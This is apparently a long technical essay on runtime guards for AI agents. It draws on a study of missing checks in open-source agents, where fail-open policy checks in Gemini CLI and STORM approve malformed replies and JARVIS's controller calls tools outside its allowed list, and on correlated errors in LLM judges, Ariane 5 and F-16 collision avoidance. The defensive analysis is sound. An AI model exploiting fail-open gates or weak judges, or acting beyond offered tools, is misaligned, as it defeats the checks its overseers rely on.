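Almost half of the gaps arise after the call. An unvalidated action is one of the easiest to fix, because the program already has the list of tools it offered and can check the requested name against it. Goose, another general-purpose agent, accepts the names of tools it did not offer. In JARVIS, which assigns tasks to other AI models, the controlling model selected a tool outside its list in all five test runs, with no attacker involved.

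Path-dependent checks cover some routes to an action but not others, much as Railway delayed deletions made in its dashboard but not those made through its API. For example, SWE-agent, which repairs software, limits the model to one action per reply, but only one of the components that read replies enforces the limit.

A check can also return the correct result but have no effect. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy engine rejected a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision.

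### Failing open in STORM and Gemini CLI

STORM's topic check rejects a topic only if the model's reply begins with "No". Applying that test to some plausible replies gives these results:

| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| "Yes." | Approved |
| "No. The input violates reason 2" | Rejected |
| "The answer is No." | Approved |
| "I can't help with that." | Approved |
| An empty reply | Approved |
| "None of the reasons apply." | Rejected |

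The model can answer yes, answer no or return something the program cannot interpret, but the code has only two branches for a completed reply. Most uninterpretable replies end up in the branch that approves. The last row shows the opposite error, where the code rejects "None" because it begins with "No". These errors do little harm in STORM, where the worst result is an article on an unsuitable topic, but the same code would be dangerous if it were used to approve payments.

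Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has an optional policy check that asks a model whether to allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. The code has six ways to return a verdict, and five of them allow the call. The check allows the call if the model's reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request to the model fails. Two later guards would block the call if the check raised an error, but they never receive one because the check returns these failures as ordinary approvals. More guards after the check would not help unless they could distinguish a real approval from a failure.

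Weng and colleagues use "fail-open" for any case where a program substitutes a default for an invalid reply, even if the default is cautious. JARVIS, for example, makes no tool call unless it finds a "yes". So not all of the 146 fail-open gaps let an action through unchecked.

### The runtime test

A gap affects security only if a bad reply can pass through it and cause harm. All 1,697 gaps were therefore examined by hand, and the ones that seemed dangerous were tested.

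| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Gaps between needed and implemented constraints | 1,697 |
| Gaps on outputs through which a bad reply could cause harm | 290 |
| Gaps where adding the missing constraint would prevent or limit that harm | 114 |
| Separate mechanisms behind those 114 gaps | 60 |
| Mechanisms that triggered in the test | 38 |

Screening removed 83% of the gaps. The largest group, 716 gaps, arose before the model had replied, and other checks in the program covered 303 more. Screening also removed gaps that could only crash the program or lower the quality of its work. A gap that leads to a wrong summary therefore doesn't count as dangerous here, although a user might care about it a lot.

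The team rated the severity of 30 of the 60 mechanisms as high or critical. More than a third needed no attacker, because a mistake by the model could trigger them. A mechanism counted as triggered even if it worked only occasionally, and one succeeded in only one of ten attempts. The count of 38 therefore includes every mechanism the team could trigger, but doesn't measure how often each would occur.

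The researchers then fixed each of the 38 problems by enforcing the missing constraint, and reported the problems and fixes privately to the developers. All 38 fixes stopped the original input, and 35 also stopped a variant of it. The team judged that 23 closed the problem completely. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines, and even the longest were small relative to the systems they repaired.

A single variant is a weak test, since an attacker can keep trying new ones. There is also little evidence on whether the fixes block legitimate replies. The team could run the systems' existing tests for 19 of the fixes, and those tests passed, but developers wrote them before the new checks existed.

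The share of gaps that were dangerous varied widely among the ten patterns. Adding the missing constraint would have prevented or limited harm in 23 of the 138 gaps for unvalidated actions and 23 of the 101 for path-dependent checks, but in only one of the 146 for fail-open handling. The fail-open figure is probably low partly because an attacker who can influence a reply can often make it a well-formed approval, which stricter handling of malformed replies would not stop. Screening also excluded features that are off by default. A developer with little time would probably do best to start by checking each requested action against the list of actions offered, on every route that leads to it.

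### How much weight the figures can bear

Every figure about gaps depends on a model-written list of needed constraints. If the list is too demanding, the programs will look worse than they are. The model that wrote the list did not receive the code, but whoever described the jobs could see it, so the descriptions may have carried over some of the code's assumptions. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, and leaving them out changed the gap rate by less than one percentage point, which suggests that leaks from the code had little effect. The results still depend on the reviewers' judgment of whether each constraint was necessary.

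The paper reports close agreement between the two reviewers, from 0.91 to 0.99 on a measure called Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect. On Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, the same judgments score as low as 0.33. Both measures have the form

(pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₐ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. They differ in how they estimate pₑ.

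Suppose two reviewers judge 100 items. Both accept 92, both reject 2, and each rejects 3 that the other accepts. They agree on 94% of the items, and each accepts 95%. Kappa estimates chance agreement as 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which gives a score of 0.37. AC1 estimates it as 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives 0.93.

Kappa is known to give low values when nearly all items belong in one category, which is why Weng and colleagues chose AC1. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial", do not carry over to AC1. The choice of statistic can change how strong the agreement in a study appears. In a hospital audit, *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one pair of raters scored 0.63 on kappa and 0.885 on AC1. In the example with 100 items, AC1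 is high even though the two reviewers agreed on only two of the eight items that either of them rejected.

In Weng and colleagues' data, the verdicts score 0.96 on both measures. Kappa is lower for the steps that established what a call needs: 0.33 for whether a description was neutral, 0.45 for whether it was faithful to the code, and 0.60 for the needed constraints. The comparison of the two lists therefore seems more reliable than the list of needed constraints.

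The reviewers were also judging answers that models had already proposed, which makes agreement easier than if each reviewer had written answers from scratch. All three reviewers co-wrote the paper. A stronger test would measure how closely lists match when outside engineers write their own for a few dozen call sites.

Other studies support the general picture without confirming the exact figures. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. Of the 148 in which an agent could run commands, 93% had approval or authorization controls, and 70% could isolate the commands from the rest of the computer. But the controls did not always cover every route to the same action, and only 8 of the 157 projects had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The study recorded whether a safeguard was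 present, not whether it worked, and did not calculate agreement between reviewers. The two samples also overlap, since both include Gemini CLI, Codex and Goose.

Earlier research also found incomplete checking. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 open-source applications that supply a model with retrieved documents and found more than three types of integration defect in 77% of them.

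All these samples are public code. A bank's private agent may have stricter controls, or it may have had fewer outside readers to notice missing ones. Popular projects have many users who can report faults, so choosing them is not obviously unfair. Among the 40 systems, larger programs had about the same gap rate as smaller ones.

The runtime test replaced the systems' usual models with a single one, deepseek-v4-flash. For 15 of the 22 mechanisms that did not trigger, the reason was that the model or its provider's safety layer refused to produce the harmful value. Another model might refuse more or less often, so a developer who switches models can expose or hide such a gap without changing any code. Checks in code depend less on the model. In Ahn and Kim's assistant, they held in all 270 runs across three models.

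## The missing range check on Ariane 5

The engineers who designed guidance software for the European rockets Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 considered checking the size of a number but decided they could do without the check. The first Ariane 5 exploded on 4 June 1996, less than a minute into its flight. Software engineers then argued over whether a written precondition would have saved the rocket. Its backup unit failed for the same reason as the main unit, which can also happen in any AI system that uses one model to check another.

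### How the flight failed

According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. It sends these measurements to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

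1. Before launch, each unit runs an alignment routine to find north and the direction of gravity. The results mean nothing once the rocket moves, but the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.
2. The routine calculates a value called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so this value grew much larger than anyone had expected.
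3. The software converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off the value passed the maximum, and the conversion caused an error.
4. No code handled the error at that point, so each unit followed its general rule for errors and shut down its processor. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one about 0.05 seconds later.
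5. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, began to break up and triggered its self-destruct system.

The routine would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the error. On Ariane 4, it kept running after lift-off so that a countdown interrupted in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. Launch crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

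The conversion needs the invariant that the horizontal bias stays in the range from −32,768 to 32,767. The unit detected the violation because the failed conversion raised an error, but it had no code around the conversion to handle an oversized value before the general rule shut everything down.

### Why engineers left the conversion unprotected

The designers wanted to use no more than 80% of the unit's computing capacity, and every protection used some of it. They identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left horizontal bias and two others unprotected, reasoning that each either had a physical limit or stayed far below the maximum.

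Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, defend this decision as sound for Ariane 4, arguing that an engineer who has proved that something cannot happen is entitled not to check for it. But the analysis the Inquiry Board describes was weaker than a proof. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values horizontal bias might take after lift-off. Ariane 4's safe flights may therefore have owed more to its gentler trajectory than to the analysis.

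The source code contained no explanation for leaving the variable unprotected. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so an engineer who read both the code and the specification would still not have seen the conflict.

### The case for a written precondition

Jean-Marc Jézéquel, a computer scientist, and Bertrand Meyer, who had introduced design by contract, blamed the reuse of a component that did not state its limits. In their view, the conversion function should have carried the precondition

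horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias.

In the magazine version of *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) say that a precondition would "probably" have prevented the crash, and give three ways it could have helped. Reviewers would have checked that every call satisfied the precondition. Testers could have switched on the check and seen it fail. The check could also have stayed on in flight, although Jézéquel and Meyer thought the limits on computing capacity made this unlikely.

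Ken Garlington developed flight-control software for military aircraft. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he doubted that the project's engineers would have written the condition, tested it or benefited from it in flight.

### Writing the right condition

The engineers considered an overflow improbable, so they might not have written a precondition against it. Garlington also pointed out that the proposed condition has no lower bound, so a value of −40,000 would pass and then cause the same error. The upper bound is easy to get wrong too, because such software often scales a value before converting it. If the software multiplied by 100, a bias of 400 would pass a test against 32,767 and then become 40,000, which is too large to convert.

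Another of his objections applies only to the web version of the article, where the function receives an integer, so the dangerous conversion would have happened before the check. The magazine version has the right type.

Garlington is right that conditions are easy to get wrong, but he seems too doubtful that anyone would have written this one. The limits follow directly from the 16-bit format, and the engineers had already listed horizontal bias among the seven variables at risk. They knew it had to stay within those limits and believed it always would.

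Checking whether Ariane 5 met the condition would have been harder, because it required the rocket's trajectory, which the supplier of the unit did not have in its specification. Garlington adds that the fault lay in how the unit behaved within the whole rocket, for which a different company was responsible. A reviewer at the supplier could have read a perfect precondition and still lacked the trajectory needed to check it.

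The Board nevertheless thought that declaring the unit's limits would have exposed the conflict, and said such declarations should be mandatory for critical equipment. This supports the main point of Jézéquel and Meyer's article, though a sentence in a manual might have worked as well as a line of code. Replying to Garlington, Jézéquel agreed that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, but said it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it. Garlington's critique does not refute this narrower claim, which applies equally to a shop that reuses its refund gate for sales in another currency.

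### Exercising the condition in a test

A precondition checked during testing can fail only if a test supplies a value that violates it. Nobody tested the inertial units with Ariane 5's trajectory. The project had planned to include the units in its full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of them instead.

The engineers made this choice because they regarded the units as already qualified, could not generate test signals precise enough for the navigation software, and could simulate equipment failures only with a model. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but considered it risky to assume that earlier tests or use on Ariane 4 had validated the units for a different rocket.

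After the crash, investigators ran the units' software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure. Such a test before launch would have exposed the fault even without a precondition, because the processor would have stopped. Garlington therefore seems right on this point. A precondition would have made the cause easier to find, but the project lacked the test needed to expose the fault.

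### Responding in flight

Leaving the precondition check on during flight would not have saved the rocket either. A violated precondition raises an exception, which is an error that interrupts normal execution. The specification required the unit to shut down after any exception, so the check would have stopped the processor just before the conversion did.

The unit failed closed by shutting down, but a rocket needs to know its orientation throughout the flight. The unit could not restart, because recalculating the orientation after a shutdown is too difficult. The main computer could have rejected the diagnostic data, but it would then have had no orientation data. The Board considered the loss of the rocket inevitable once both units had stopped.

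Nothing needed the alignment result after lift-off, so a better response would have been to replace any value above 32,767 with 32,767, or to stop the alignment routine and let the rest of the unit continue. The same replacement would be dangerous for a velocity used in steering, because the computer would act on a false reading. The right response depends on what the value is used for, which a range check cannot determine.

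The Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and, where possible, confining an error to the task that caused it. It also recommended never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best estimates. To follow that last recommendation, designers need a safe fallback, which they have to plan as carefully as the check.

### Two identical units

The standby unit did not help because it ran the same software on nearly the same measurements. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts at once.

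A backup works well against random, independent failures. If each unit fails in one flight out of 1,000, both fail in one flight out of 1,000,000. But a design fault is present in every copy. Any unit with this software would have stopped on Ariane 5's trajectory, so adding more copies would not have helped. The Board traced the automatic shutdown to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures and treating software as correct until it was shown to be faulty.

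One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which different teams write programs for the same task and the programs vote. The Knight–Leveson experiment tested this in 1986 by having 27 programmers separately write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran each of the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

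Many of the programs, including ones by different agents and in different programming languages, contained the same geometrical mistake. The task called for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. However, one program failed 10,469 times, which accounted for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the average would have been about 173. Voting easily overrules one bad program but cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, a 2026 study of twelve models, also found shared failures, though mixing models partly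 helped.

### The arithmetic of a model and its checker

The same reasoning applies when a language model checks another model's work. Suppose the shop's assistant makes a wrong decision in one request out of 100, and a judge misses one wrong decision out of 100. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect one undetected error in 10,000 requests. The correct formula is

P(undetected error) = P(E) × P(M | E),

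where E means that the assistant is wrong, M means that the judge misses the error, and P(M | E) is the judge's miss rate on the errors this assistant actually makes.

| Judge's miss rate on the assistant's errors | Undetected errors in 10,000 requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 100 | 1 in 100 |

A judge may miss only 1% of the errors in a test set when people planted those errors or other models made them. If it misses half of this assistant's errors, the shop will have 50 times as many undetected errors as it expects. The independence assumption is least plausible when the judge and the assistant are the same model, because whatever misled the model once may mislead it again.

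### Evidence on shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another by comparing answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

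Models are particularly bad at checking their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then judged their answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. In the shop's example, that miss rate would let through one error in about 140 requests.

Some of this was general leniency, so Jin and colleagues also had each model judge the others' errors without being told which model had made them. After adjusting for leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six models favoured their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for errors by others. A model that accepted half of comparable errors by others would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

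When the models answered the question again without seeing the proposed answer, they still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. In a more specific check, one copy of the model identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, and another copy looked for that detail without knowing either answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

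These were small models on a difficult visual task, so the 71% should not be applied directly to a refund assistant. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on text problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. It measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until a judge accepted its answer. The improvement was largest with judges from a different model family and smallest when models judged themselves. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

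Besides shared blind spots, another reason self-checking adds so little may be that some models already check their work while solving a problem, so they have less to gain from a second check. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from one family of reasoning models, Qwen3.

A judge from another company is therefore a better choice, but it isn't fully independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, two judges that each err once in 100 cases will both err in about 0.22% of cases, 22 times the rate for independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel can even do worse than its best member, because weaker judges that make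 the same mistakes outvote it.

Judges can also share a fault in their instructions, much as Ariane 5's units shared a specification. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored a live agent handling customers' transactions. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed, and did worst on problems that developed over several messages. Its instructions were to score the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalization. A different model with those instructions might well have missed the same problems.

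An exact check such as r + a ≤ p avoids most of these shared errors, but it can still rely on the same bad data as the assistant, such as a wrong price in the order record.

Where only a judge can check requests, the shop has to measure P(M | E), how often the judge misses an error, on its own assistant's errors. The review has to include requests the judge approved, since those contain its misses. In the example, a person who carefully reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen approvals would find about five errors if the judge missed half of all errors, but probably none if it missed one in 100.

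## Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Ariane 5's backup unit was a copy of the main unit, so both failed together. A different approach is to guard a complex controller with a much simpler one that has a single safety task. The F-16 has had such a guard, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, pulls up and hands control back to the pilot.

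In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student was unconscious, so he could not respond to the cockpit warning to pull up or to his instructor, who was flying nearby and radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

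### When the system takes over

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an effort to build open-source versions, divides the design into a monitor and a controller. On the F-16, they work as follows:

1. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now.
2. It compares this path with a stored map of ground heights, plus a safety margin.
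3. If the path clears the margin, the pilot keeps control. If not, the controller rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
4. The controller hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The monitor predicts the recovery because a dive is often deliberate. A pilot attacking a ground target flies straight at the ground, and the dive is safe while there is still room to pull up.

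The F-16 can use one fixed manoeuvre because its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb. Slower aircraft climb less well but turn more tightly, so their versions of the system choose among at least three manoeuvres: a climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The monitor can then wait to intervene until only one of these would still avoid the ground.

### Why avoiding collisions ranks last

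The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. "Do no harm" comes first because a faulty sensor could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, during aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for a recovery manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt a recovery.

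The designers ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. The designers defined a needless intervention using "time available", the time left until a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

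Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller margins and gives less protection, or they can turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more.

Auto GCAS fails open, meaning that it does not intervene when its data are doubtful. This makes sense for a trained pilot, who is usually flying safely and could be killed by a wrong intervention, but not for the shop's refund gate. The off switch can't be copied directly either, because a shop's staff may need to disable a gate, but the model behind it should have no way to do so.

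### The record

The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* later put the count at 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the first save came within months, when the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack. In two other saves, over Nevada, it acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force told Popular Science that both pilots had passed out, regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

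Crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 deaths, and AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The FAA VAIL Project states that no F-16 had crashed this way in the more than eight years since the system was installed. This is strong evidence, but it comes from a project that promotes the technology.

Counts of saves leave out needless pull-ups, which the Air Force could measure because the system records data on every activation. During development, researchers looked for cases in which the system might impede pilots on standard tactical missions, according to SpaceDaily's *NASA Pioneered Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Operational*.

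### Recoverable states

This design is an example of the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex primary controller normally operates the system, a monitor checks its intended actions, and a switch transfers control to a simple fallback when necessary. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), autonomous systems often use this architecture because engineers struggle to verify AI controllers directly.

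The monitor must switch while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Let x be the state of the system, u the command that the primary controller requests, and F(x, u) the state that would follow. Let b(x) be the fallback's command and A the set of allowed states, such as all those in which the aircraft has not hit the ground. The designer needs a set R of recoverable states for which

- R ⊆ A, and
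- if x is in R, then F(x, b(x)) is in R.

The gate passes u on if F(x, u) is in R, and otherwise sends the fallback b(x). If the system starts in R, it stays there, because every step either passes this test or uses the fallback. This argument is Hoare's rule of iteration again, and it holds whatever the primary controller requests, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the safety proof.

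Consider a car driving towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so the car's state is recoverable if

d ≥ v²/10.

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the gate checks a request every tenth of a second:

| Distance now | Request | Distance after 0.1 s | Stopping distance then | Decision |
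|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | Keep speed | 43 m | 40 m | Allow |
| 43 m | Keep speed | 41 m | 40 m | Allow |
| 43 m | Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 41 m | 42 m | Brake |
| 41 m | Keep speed | 39 m | 40 m | Brake |

In the last row, the gate starts braking 41 metres from the wall, and the car stops one metre short of it. A gate that tested only whether the next state was allowed, d > 0, could wait until the car was one metre away. The car would then hit the wall at 19.7 metres per second, compared with 20 without braking.

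The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the car's braking. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², stopping takes 50 metres, and a car that starts braking 41 metres from the wall will hit it at about 8.5 metres per second. A cautious designer could always assume a wet road, but the gate would then brake about half a second too early on a dry one. Auto GCAS's safety margins involve the same compromise.

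The gate can also brake when the driver was about to steer safely around the wall. R contains only states from which braking works, so the gate is not fully transparent. Adding swerving as a fallback would enlarge R and reduce needless interventions.

For many systems, R is too complicated to calculate in advance. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by simulating its fallback from the current state. The simulation has to end in a state in which the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still for a car or circling at a safe height for an aeroplane. Longer simulations are less reliable because small errors grow.

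Near the edge of R, a simple switch may alternate rapidly between the primary controller and the fallback. Auto GCAS prevents this by continuing the recovery until the aircraft is clear. Another method replaces the primary controller's request with the closest safe command. In the third row of the table, it would reduce the acceleration from 5 to about 2.4 m/s² and leave the brakes off.

Designers usually verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback thoroughly, which is feasible if all three are simple. Hobbs and colleagues also describe designs with an unverified fallback. In these designs, a neural network can generate an escape path, which the monitor accepts only after checking all of it. If a later path fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed.

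Guards can conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, and climbing may prevent only one of these. Separate guards can deal with the more serious danger first, but may then break the other rule. A combined guard can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, but it costs more to develop.

### A neural network that steers an aircraft

Commercial aviation requires certain failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Testing a neural network for that long on one aircraft would take about 114,000 years, so engineers have looked for ways to limit the damage a faulty network can do.

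*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a demonstration of an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stays on the runway or taxiway, and a second requirement is that it rarely stops there unnecessarily.

Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance. One uses GPS, one finds the painted line with ordinary image processing, and one adds up measured accelerations. The program continually selects the most reliable monitor, usually GPS. Another component then makes the aircraft continue normally, slow down or halt, depending partly on how far from the line it would be when it stopped. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce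 their uncertainty, so the aircraft may not have to stop.

To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The presentation gives no rates of failures or unnecessary stops, so it shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is. The monitors are not fully independent of the network or of each other. Glare could mislead both the network and the image-processing monitor, and that monitor can reset the GPS monitor's position.

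Cofer asks whether a monitor and a fallback can be easier to verify than the network they guard. They probably can for taxiing, since the monitor only has to establish that the aircraft is well within the runway, and stopping is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so the team added a conventional avoidance function for the project's next problem, avoiding other aircraft.

### Shielding and newer work

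In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Developers can discourage dangerous actions by giving them low rewards, but the program may still take those actions to gain other rewards, so this guarantees nothing once the program is in use. A shield is a gate that replaces unsafe actions before they take effect, so it can protect a robot even while the robot learns by trial and error. Hobbs and colleagues say that how best to use a shield during training is still an open question. One risk is that a program trained behind a shield will depend on it and behave badly without it.

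*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applied Simplex to a neural network that controls the voltage in a small power grid. While the fallback is in control, the system retrains the network. In detailed simulations, the grid stayed safe even when attackers tried to mislead the network. The safety proof covers any command the network might send, so a successful attack on the network can affect the grid's performance but not its safety.

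Networks that interpret images are harder to guard, because the monitor may have no other source for the state. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) has the network estimate its uncertainty about each runway feature it detects. The paper then applies a test developed for GPS receivers, which checks whether several measurements are consistent with one position. This test can expose one bad measurement among good ones, but is less likely to catch an error that shifts all of them together.

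In the lecture *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu (2024) described a way to determine what a monitor should check. Engineers replace the network with a simplified model, calculate which outputs would keep the whole system safe, and check the real network's outputs against the result.

### Which AI services have a safe fallback

The F-16's guard needs a measurable state, a predictable next state and a safe fallback. AI services meet these conditions to different degrees.

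| Service | Measurable state | Predictable next state | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | Yes, r and p | Yes, r + a | Refuse |
| Coding agent that edits files | Yes | Yes, by running the command on a temporary copy | Discard the changes |
| Chatbot asked about chemistry | Only through a judge | Only through a judge | Usually refuse |
| Assistant that emails outsiders | Partly | No, because recipients may forward or act on the email | Only before sending |
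| Agent that changes flights | Mostly | Partly, because fares and seats change | Depends on the step |

The refund gate is simpler than the F-16's system because refusing a payment leaves r unchanged. Every allowed state is therefore recoverable, and the gate never has to act early. Withholding a chat reply is usually safe too, but someone who asks how to stop heavy bleeding needs an answer. For such questions, a fixed text with first-aid steps and an emergency number would be a better fallback.

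Refusing an action halfway through a transaction can cause harm. Suppose a customer asks an agent to move them to a later flight. The agent cancels the old ticket, and a gate then blocks the purchase of the new one because the fare has risen above the customer's limit. Each decision followed its rule, but the customer now has no ticket.

The remedy is to treat a state as recoverable only if the program has a prepared way to reach an acceptable end. Here, that means the customer holds either the old ticket or the new one. If the airline lets the agent hold a seat at a fixed fare, the steps could be:

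| Last step completed | What the customer has | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Old ticket | Stop |
| Hold a new seat | Old ticket and held seat | Release the seat |
| Cancel the old ticket | Held seat | Buy the held seat |
| Buy the new seat | New ticket | Stop |

After the cancellation, the safe action is to finish the purchase, so the gate should block the cancellation unless a seat is on hold and the program has reserved the money for it. Without that reserve, a spending limit could block the purchase, much as two of an aircraft's guards can conflict. If the hold lasts ten minutes and a purchase can take one, the program has to start buying within nine minutes, even if the model is still writing to the customer.

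Buying the new ticket before cancelling the old one would also ensure that the customer always has a ticket, but they might end up paying for both. If the airline offers a single operation that exchanges one ticket for another, the agent should use it, since it has no halfway state.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar check for vehicles. Most driving monitors test whether a command would cause a collision. This one also tests whether the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. A booking agent's gate could likewise test whether the agent could still finish its task within the customer's budget and deadline.

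Developers can also make more states recoverable, as Railway's 48-hour delay does for deleted data and drafts do for emails. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a guard where a simple controller can do the job, because every guard adds cost and parts that can fail. For example, an airline may not need an agent for flight changes if a fixed form can handle them.

### What the safety standards credit

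IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, treats protective functions separately from a machine's ordinary controls and rates them by how rarely they fail when needed. At the second of its four levels, a function needed no more than once a year must fail fewer than one in 100 times it is needed. If a machine's controls cause a dangerous situation once every ten years, an independent guard at this level would reduce accidents to fewer than one every 1,000 years.

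The same failure rate would be far less reassuring for an AI agent. If the agent requested one forbidden action a day, a guard that failed one time in 100 would let through three or four a year. An attacker could also repeat any request that succeeded.

ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft first published in 2017, describes monitors and fallbacks that limit what a complex function, such as a neural network, can make the aircraft do. According to Cofer, its developers wanted the US aviation regulator to let manufacturers change that function without recertifying the whole aircraft. A 2021 edition also allows designs that don't switch to a fallback.

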